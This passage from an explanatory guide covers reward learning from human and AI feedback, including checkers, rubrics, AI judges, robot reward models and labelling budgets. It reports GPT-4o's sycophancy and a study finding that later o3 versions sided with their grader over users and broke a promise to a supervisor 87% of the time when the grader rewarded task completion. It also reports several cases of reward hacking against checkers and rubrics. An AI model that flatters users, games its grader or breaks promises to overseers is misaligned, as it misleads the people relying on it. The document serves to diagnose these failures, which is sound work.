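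OpenAI called this an early assessment and published no experiment that isolated the thumbs signal. It suspected that several changes that each looked beneficial alone had together caused the problem. In an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's automatic tests looked good, and the users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update. The user trial could not have settled whether the model was sycophantic, because it measured the same short-term approval that the new reward had encouraged. One direct test for sycophancy is to ask the same factual question several times, with the user stating a different opinion each time, and count how often the answer changes to match.

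### Policies that follow the grader

A policy may also learn to work out what earns reward from its grader, the program or model that scores its outputs. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because such a policy behaves correctly whenever the grader rewards correct behaviour.

One test changes what the model has learned about the grader. Researchers train two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, with a different set for each copy. In one set, the grader prefers one style of Python code and users prefer another. In the other set, these preferences are reversed. If each copy writes code in the style its grader prefers, the model is following the grader. The documents have to describe both the grader's and the users' preferences, because a model that learns only the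 grader's preference may infer that users share it.

The researchers tested OpenAI's o3 at four stages of one training run that included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, the company's leadership and a fictional EU law. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader.

In the next experiment, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed for its task, so honesty conflicted with completing the task.

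| Version | Promises broken when the grader rewards completing the task | Promises broken when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The later version's honesty therefore depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader. Højmark and colleagues checked whether later versions simply absorbed the documents better or reasoned for longer, and found that neither explained the change. When they tried the method on models they had trained to please a particular party, it usually identified the right one. The exception was the model trained to please users, which slightly favoured the grader on three of four tests.

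The study doesn't measure how often human feedback causes reward-seeking, because this training run focused on capabilities and the grader in the documents scored code. But a policy that adapts to whatever its grader rewards will learn what a labeller overlooks as well as what the labeller wants. More tests of the same kind won't reveal this if the policy can infer what they reward.

### Labellers who want different things

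Suppose a third of labellers want brief answers, a third want full explanations and a third want careful warnings. They score each of four answers out of 10.

| Answer | People who want brevity | People who want explanations | People who want warnings | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 9 | 4 | 4 | 5.7 |
| Full explanation | 4 | 9 | 4 | 5.7 |
| Careful warnings | 4 | 4 | 9 | 5.7 |
| A bit of each | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |

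The mixture has the highest average but is nobody's first choice. It also gets the highest reward when the reward model is trained on comparisons. Two of the three groups prefer it to any given alternative, so the Bradley-Terry model puts its reward log 2, or 0.69, above the others. If the reference policy writes all four answers equally often, the best policy under the KL penalty writes the mixture 40% of the time at β = 1 and 91% at β = 0.2. Strong optimisation replaces three answers that a third of people each love with one that everybody finds acceptable.

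Low agreement alone doesn't prove that labellers want different things. Gooding and Mansoor report that researchers judging Reddit summaries agreed about 80% of the time on the easiest comparisons and 65% on the hardest. After discussion, they agreed about 95% of the time. Much of their disagreement therefore came from oversights or unclear standards, although some researchers may have given way to colleagues.

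Repeating some questions helps to separate random mistakes from differences in standards. If two people want the same thing and each makes a random mistake 10% of the time, each will agree with the other, and with their own earlier answers, on 82% of two-way choices (0.9² + 0.1²). If people agree with themselves much more often than with others, they are probably applying different standards. The students who compared translations fit this pattern, although people who remember their first answers will look more consistent than they are.

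*The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 95 papers and concluded that it was still unclear how to collect and use feedback on highly subjective preferences. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI acknowledged that no single default personality could suit all 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week.

### Which remedies work

Fresh labels are the best-supported remedy for a reward model that errs on unfamiliar outputs. They prevented the endless rallies seen in Pong, and Gao and colleagues' formula gives a rough estimate of their benefit. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, a single reinforcement learning run to d = 4 ends with a true reward of 2.6. Four runs that each cover a distance of 1, with a new reward model before each, would end at 4.0. This assumes that distances add up and that the coefficients stay the same, neither of which the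 researchers tested.

Teams also have to decide what to do with old labels. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) describes three options: training the reward model on only the newest comparisons, on all comparisons collected so far, or on a fixed-size sample from every round. Using all the comparisons keeps the most information, but training takes more compute with each round. New labels do not help if the labellers keep making the same mistake.

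An ensemble scores each output with several reward models and can give a low score when they disagree. Aouad and colleagues cite studies in which ensembles reduced over-optimisation, but one found that ensembles did not eliminate reward hacking. Models that learn from the same labels tend to share errors, and an ensemble cannot detect an error that all its members make. An ensemble is most useful for finding outputs that people should check.

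A KL limit takes little compute, but it slows optimisation without improving its direction. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the true reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, so a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early. They caution that other settings might give a different result. When Singhal and colleagues tripled the penalty's coefficient, WebGPT answers shrank from 230 tokens to 120, but answers in the other two datasets stayed about the same length. In all three datasets, the AI judges preferred answers from models trained with the usual penalty.

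Early stopping can prevent over-optimisation. In one of Raychev and colleagues' runs, the policy's rating, on a scale like the one used in chess, peaked at 803 but had fallen to 501 by the end. A policy trained with an untrained judge finished at 542, so the run had lost all the benefit of training the judge. To know when to stop, a team needs a measure of quality other than the reward, such as a small set of human comparisons every few hundred steps. Early stopping won't remove a bias that raises the reward from the first step, such as a bias towards longer outputs.

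Separate criteria are the most promising remedy when labellers want different things. They helped the robot that served toast, and they let a team see which trade-offs it is making. They can also reveal a consistent labelling error, for example when accuracy falls while overall approval rises. But someone has to weigh the criteria against each other, and the GPT-4o update shows that a new signal can disrupt that weighting. A separate penalty can also make training fail. When Singhal and colleagues penalised length, the reward stopped improving on two of their three datasets.

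### A diagnostic table

| Application | Symptom | Likely cause | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots and games | The predicted reward rises, but the player only keeps the rally going | The reward model learned from early clips only | Have people judge clips from the current policy |
| Robots and games | The player lets the ball past to get an easy hit | Labellers reward hitting the ball more than scoring | Compare a sample of labels with the real score |
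| Robots and games | Labellers split evenly over which run is better | Labellers care about different criteria | Ask about each criterion separately and repeat some questions |
| Translation | The quality metric rises, but outputs are too long or in the wrong language | The metric errs on unfamiliar outputs | Check language, length and overlap with references |
| Translation | User ratings bring no improvement | Users are rating the product or the purchase | Train on shuffled ratings and have bilingual judges rate a sample |
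| Summarisation | Summaries of different posts start to look alike | Over-optimisation | Have people compare summaries from several stages of training |
| Summarisation | The policy copies whole sentences | Labellers use copying as a quick sign of accuracy | Measure copying and compare labels with the researchers' own |
| Question answering | Approval rises, but accuracy does not | Answers have become more persuasive | Measure how many wrong answers labellers accept when the truth is known |
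| Instruction following | Answers get longer as the win rate rises | Length bias in the labels, the reward model or both | Compare answers of equal length, and test the reward model on pairs where the shorter answer is better |
| Instruction following | The model agrees with whatever the user believes | Users reward agreement | Ask the same question with different stated opinions |
| Instruction following | The model behaves well only when the grader rewards it | Reward-seeking | Change what the model has learned about the grader and measure its behaviour |
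| Instruction following | Answers are bland, and few people rate them highly | Averaging over people who want different things | Compare ratings by group, and people's agreement with themselves and with others |

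## Choosing the source of feedback for a new application

Human comparisons are one possible source of reward, and often not the first to try. A team starting a new application can choose a source by asking four questions in order.

1. Can a program check whether an output succeeded? If so, its verdict can be the reward.
2. If not, can someone write a rubric that lists what a good answer to each prompt must contain and avoid? An AI model can then mark outputs against it.
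3. If nobody can write such a list, does an AI judge's overall preference match people's on a sample? If so, the AI judge can label the rest.
4. What remains? People judge that, and they also judge the samples that test the other three sources.

This order starts with the feedback whose mistakes are easiest to trace. A developer can trace a program's wrong verdict to a line of code and a wrong rubric mark to one criterion, but an overall preference doesn't show where a mistake came from. The questions also apply to parts of a task, so a program can run the code in an answer while people judge the explanation.

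### Checks by a program

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained the model R1-Zero on mathematics, coding and logic problems without a learned reward model. The model had to put its final answer in a fixed format so a program could compare it with the known answer, and code had to pass prepared tests. The model received a second, equally weighted reward for keeping its reasoning between set markers. The team trained it with GRPO on groups of 16 answers. Accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

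The team avoided learned reward models for reasoning because it had seen policies exploit them in long training runs. But R1-Zero's text was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, which the checks did not penalise. For the finished model, R1, the team added example conversations, a reward for staying in one language, and learned rewards for helpfulness and safety. It used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because more steps with them led to reward hacking. The 66,000 comparisons used to train the helpfulness reward came from an earlier DeepSeek model, not from people.

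A large gain does not prove that the checks caused it. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, cites a finding that random and even incorrect rewards can work like correct ones for some models, such as Qwen2.5-Math. A control run with random rewards tests for this, as shuffled ratings did in the eBay study.

Checkers also make mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of them. Rule-based mathematics checkers almost never accept a wrong answer, but they reject 7% to 14% of right ones, for example because the model wrote "0.5" and the answer key has "1/2". Software tests tend instead to accept wrong code. On 28.5% of sampled tasks from the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, an automated attacker found a fix that passed the tests but was known to be wrong.

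If the mistakes are random, they multiply the strength of the learning signal by

J = 1 − share of wrong outputs accepted − share of right outputs rejected

A checker that accepts 5% of wrong outputs and rejects 15% of right ones has a J of 0.8, so the model learns more slowly but still in the right direction. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, and the model still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% when no rewards were reversed, but another model collapsed when only 30% were reversed.

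Mistakes that a policy can learn to trigger do far more damage. When a checker accepted wrong answers containing the word "python", accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a sound checker. A team should therefore check whether the wrong outputs that pass share a feature the policy could reproduce. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports a milder case, in which tests accepted some wrong programs. The model still improved, and the reward going to wrong programs stayed flat, probably because each gap in the tests was specific to one task and the model could not exploit it elsewhere.

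Many checks can show that an answer is wrong but not that it is right. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that checks of a necessary condition have this limit. For example, checking that an invoice's items add up to its total can reveal an error, but an invoice that passes may still bill the wrong customer. Such a check is useful for penalising wrong answers, but the reward for good ones has to come from another source.

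### Rubrics

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had an AI model write 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or scientific question, using a reference answer as a guide. Each criterion was essential (weight 1.0), important (0.7), optional (0.3) or a pitfall to avoid (0.9). A second model marks which criteria an answer meets, and

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

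Suppose a rubric for a question about chest pain has one criterion of each kind. An answer says to call an ambulance (essential), avoids suggesting a drug dose (pitfall) and uses plain language (optional), but omits the warning signs (important). It scores 2.2 out of 2.9, or 0.76. The researchers also tried having the judge read the whole rubric and give a single score from 1 to 10, which worked better overall.

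They tested several rewards on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with scoring rubrics written by doctors.

| Reward during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's overall score | 23.9% |
| Judge's overall score, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by AI without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by AI from a reference answer | 35.9% |

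On HealthBench, AI-written rubrics were about as good as human-written ones, but only when the AI had a trusted answer to work from. This test favours rubrics, however, because HealthBench scores answers with them.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether such gains are real. They trained a model on medical questions using a strong judge, then had three leading AI models compare its answers with the original model's. When given the rubric, the three preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but without it they preferred the original on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

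The design of the rubrics may explain this. About 90% of their weight rewarded including something, and less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. It is easier to list what an answer should mention than all the ways it could mislead. Using a cheaper, weaker judge made the problem worse. Early in training, all three leading models rejected 39% of the criteria that this judge had newly marked as met, and the share later rose to 65%.

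All of those judges were AI models, so the best human evidence for rubrics comes from Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*. They used a language model to extract research goals from published papers, with ten criteria for each goal. The model being trained wrote research plans, and a frozen copy of its starting version graded them. Machine learning experts, who spent 225 hours on the evaluation, preferred the trained model's plans for 70% of the goals and approved 84% of the criteria. Plans had grown much longer in early runs, so the researchers imposed a strict length limit, an easy protection against the padding that Mahmoud and colleagues saw.

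Rubrics can also complement program checks. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work in which combining checks for closed problems with rubrics for open questions gave better results than using either alone. Whichever combination a team uses, it should have people compare outputs from before and after training without showing them the rubric.

### AI preference labels

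Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, repeated the Reddit summary experiment with an AI model, PaLM 2, in place of the labellers. The model read a post and two summaries, wrote down its reasons and gave a probability that each summary was better. The researchers ran each pair twice, swapping the order of the summaries, and averaged the results, because models can favour a summary for its position. The smallest version of PaLM 2 chose the summary in the same position both times for 56% of pairs.

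They trained one policy on these labels and another on the original human labels, and did the same for dialogue. People then judged the results.

| Measure | AI labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the imitation model's | 71% | 73% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 59% | 61% |
| Helpful replies preferred to the starting model's | 63% | 64% |
| Replies rated harmless (starting model: 64%) | 88% | 76% |

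When people compared summaries directly, they chose the policy trained on AI labels over the one trained on human labels half the time. This is strong evidence because people judged the final outputs. The AI labels matched human ones 78% of the time, slightly more than the 73% to 77% agreement among people, but this figure is weaker evidence than it seems because it covers only pairs on which the human labeller was confident. Some summaries from the policy trained on AI labels also ended with "How do I get over this?" when the post had not asked that.

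Newer AI judges still fall short of people on some tasks. In *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged suggestions for improving the design of digital products. Its agreement with the majority of human annotators was 0.48, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-5.5 reached 0.59, while experts agreed with each other at 0.72. A one-sentence instruction to judge conservatively had raised GPT-5.4's agreement from 0.40 to 0.48, so it is worth trying several prompts before rejecting an AI judge.

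*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) offers a statistical test for choosing between human and AI annotators. Several people label the same items. The test leaves out one person at a time and compares how closely that person and the AI match the others, with an allowance for the AI's lower cost. The AI passes if it wins this comparison, with statistical significance, against at least half of the people. A generous allowance or careless annotators make passing easy, so both need scrutiny. *AltRA-Test* (2026) instead checks whether agreement stays statistically no worse when the AI's labels replace some of the human ones.

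### Vision-language judges of robot behaviour

A vision-language model accepts images as well as text, so it can compare a robot's behaviour with a written goal. In *RL-VLM-F* (2024), the model receives two images and the goal, describes how well each image meets the goal, then outputs a preference based on those descriptions. These preferences train a reward model in the usual way. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses ratings instead of comparisons and includes tests on a real robot arm.

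*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative test so far. In it, 22 models scored 2,831 recordings of robots on a scale from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect). Accuracy varied widely with the robot and the scene. GPT-5 was off by an average of 0.28 points in one group of recordings and 1.37 in another.

The team also trained its own judges. Most robot recordings show successes, so the researchers created examples of failure by pairing a video with an instruction the robot had not followed, or by cutting the video short. They then trained a real robot arm with rewards from three sources. Each figure is a success rate over 20 trials.

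| Source of reward | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

With so few trials, chance could explain the gaps between the person and RoboReward, but not the failure of Gemini Robotics-ER on the first task. The person also had little labelling to do. Training lasted 6,000 steps with at most 70 per attempt, which is about 86 full-length attempts. If each took ten seconds to label, the whole job would take less than 15 minutes. An automatic judge saves little time on one such task, but becomes worthwhile when many robots practise many tasks unattended.

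Work on these judges is moving quickly. The survey *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) cites at least seven related methods from 2026, and *RoboJev* (2026) presents an open model for detecting success. *RoboJev* also cites a study of judges that give contradictory rewards to the same trajectory when the instruction is reworded. A team can test for this inconsistency in an afternoon by scoring a few recordings under several wordings.

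### Replacing people and keeping them

DeepSeek's researchers make the best case for replacing people. They argue that a model trained to copy human reasoning can't go beyond its examples, and that human solutions often leave out useful steps such as checking the work. They think progress in reasoning depends on hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computing power rather than large-scale human annotation. They expect machines to surpass people at any task that a checker can evaluate, however difficult people find it. Lee, Phatale and colleagues add that AI feedback is cheaper, estimating that an AI comparison of two summaries costs $0.06 and a human one $0.67.

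The same two groups also give good reasons to keep using human feedback. Lee, Phatale and colleagues warn that AI labels can pass on the labelling model's biases and that training can amplify them. In medicine, law and employment, they want trained human experts to remain the gold standard. DeepSeek's researchers concede that reliable rewards are difficult to build for tasks such as writing. Where they had no reliable reward, they used human annotation to create training examples and limited reinforcement learning to a few hundred steps.

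The case for replacing human feedback is convincing where correctness does not depend on opinion, as in a proof or a program. Where the aim is to satisfy people, an AI judge is useful only to the extent that it agrees with them, and that agreement can decline. In one study reviewed by Gupta and Joshi, a judge without a reference answer correctly rejected 68% of wrong outputs from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. People can therefore stop labelling in bulk once a substitute passes its test, but they need to keep labelling samples as the policy improves.

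People can also work with an AI labeller. *Labels or Preferences?* (2026) treats human comparisons as a middle tier between cheap AI labels and expensive exact labels. In each comparison, the person only picks which of two AI labels is closer to the truth.

### The same questions for generated images

Text-to-image generation is a useful test of the four questions because its output is so different. If the prompt is "three red cups on a table", an object detector can count the cups, and a rubric can cover the colour and the table. But a picture can meet these requirements and still be ugly, so judging how it looks requires people or a model trained on their feedback.

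The annotators for *ImageReward* (2023) annotated the prompt, then rated the images made from it and ranked them. Diffusion-DPO (2023) learned from pairs in which users had picked the better of two images for the same prompt. Much of the method for text carried over unchanged, including the Bradley-Terry model, the reference policy and β. According to *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), DPO avoids the instability and computational demands of reinforcement learning with images, as it does with text.

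What researchers had to adapt was the probability of an output. A language model's probability for a text is the product of its probabilities for each word. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it in many steps. Countless paths can lead to the same image, so nobody can compute the image's probability exactly. As *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024) describes, Diffusion-DPO defines the loss over the entire path and then replaces it with an upper bound that can be trained one step at a time:

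1. Add a random amount of noise to the preferred image and to the rejected one.
2. Have the current model and the reference model predict the noise in each.
3. For each image, subtract the reference model's squared error from the current model's to get a gap g.

*Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) gives the resulting loss, which in simplified notation is

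loss = −log σ(k × (g(rejected) − g(preferred)))

where k combines β, the number of steps and a weight for the step. Take k = 10 as an illustration. If the current model's error is 0.05 lower than the reference model's on the preferred image and 0.02 higher on the rejected one, the bracket is 0.07, the predicted preference is 67% and the loss is 0.40. The method applies a judgment of the finished image to every step. Later variants use separate preferences for different steps.

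By 2026, many researchers had turned to GRPO. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) cites applications from face restoration to singing-voice conversion, and a project that uses a detector of human figures as its reward model. *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* (2026), a study of a version called Flow-GRPO, cites several 2026 remedies for reward hacking and for loss of variety in a generator's output. Labellers can easily miss loss of variety when they see one image at a time, so they should sometimes see a set of images made from the same prompt.

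### A worked budget

Suppose a company wants an assistant that writes long explanations of household energy bills, and plans to pay people $20 an hour to compare 10,000 pairs of explanations. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) found that comparing two long answers took 419 seconds. At that rate, the work would take about 1,164 hours and cost about $23,300.

An AI judge at $0.06 per comparison costs $600, though longer texts would raise this price. The company first has to test it. Two people label each pair in a sample, and the company compares how often the judge agrees with the first person and how often the second person does. To measure the difference to within m, with 95% confidence, it needs about

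n = d × (1.96/m)²

pairs, where d is the share of pairs on which exactly one of the two agrees with the first person. If d is 0.3, a margin of 5 percentage points takes 461 pairs, or 922 human judgments, and costs about $2,150. A margin of 3 points takes 1,281 pairs and costs almost $6,000. The company should repeat the test on the trained policy's answers, so the table counts the cheaper sample twice.

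A program can also recalculate every amount in an explanation. Writing the program takes 40 hours at $100 an hour. To test it, people then read 300 answers that it passed and 300 that it failed, at 210 seconds each. If they find no mistakes in the 300 that passed, the true rate of wrong passes is below about 1%, with 95% confidence.

| Source | Feedback | Human validation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
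| Contractors at $20 an hour | $23,300 | – | $23,300 |
| Specialists at $100 an hour | $116,400 | – | $116,400 |
| AI judge, tested by contractors | $600 | $4,300 | $4,900 |
| AI judge, tested by specialists | $600 | $21,500 | $22,100 |
| Program that checks amounts only | $4,000 | $700 | $4,700 |

The program can't check whether an explanation is clear, so the company would probably need both the program and the AI judge, for about $9,600.

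Validation accounts for most of the AI judge's cost, and a smaller project needs just as much of it. Below about 1,900 comparisons, contractors are therefore cheaper than an AI judge that they have to test twice. They would also be cheaper for 10,000 comparisons if each took four seconds, as with the robot clips. Their wages would come to about $220, compared with $600 for the AI judge at $0.06 each. AI labels for short texts can cost far less than $0.06. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), labelling a TikTok comment cost $0.001 with GPT-5.2 and $0.083 with people, but all 5,000 human labels cost only $416.

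If people must judge long answers, the company can get more training data from each reading. In the study that measured 419 seconds per comparison, annotators who also marked the passages they liked and disliked took 455 seconds. An AI model then rewrote the disliked passages, so each comparison yielded an average of 10.4 training pairs instead of one. At $20 an hour, this lowers the labour cost per pair from $2.33 to $0.24, although pairs from a single reading share any mistake the annotator made.
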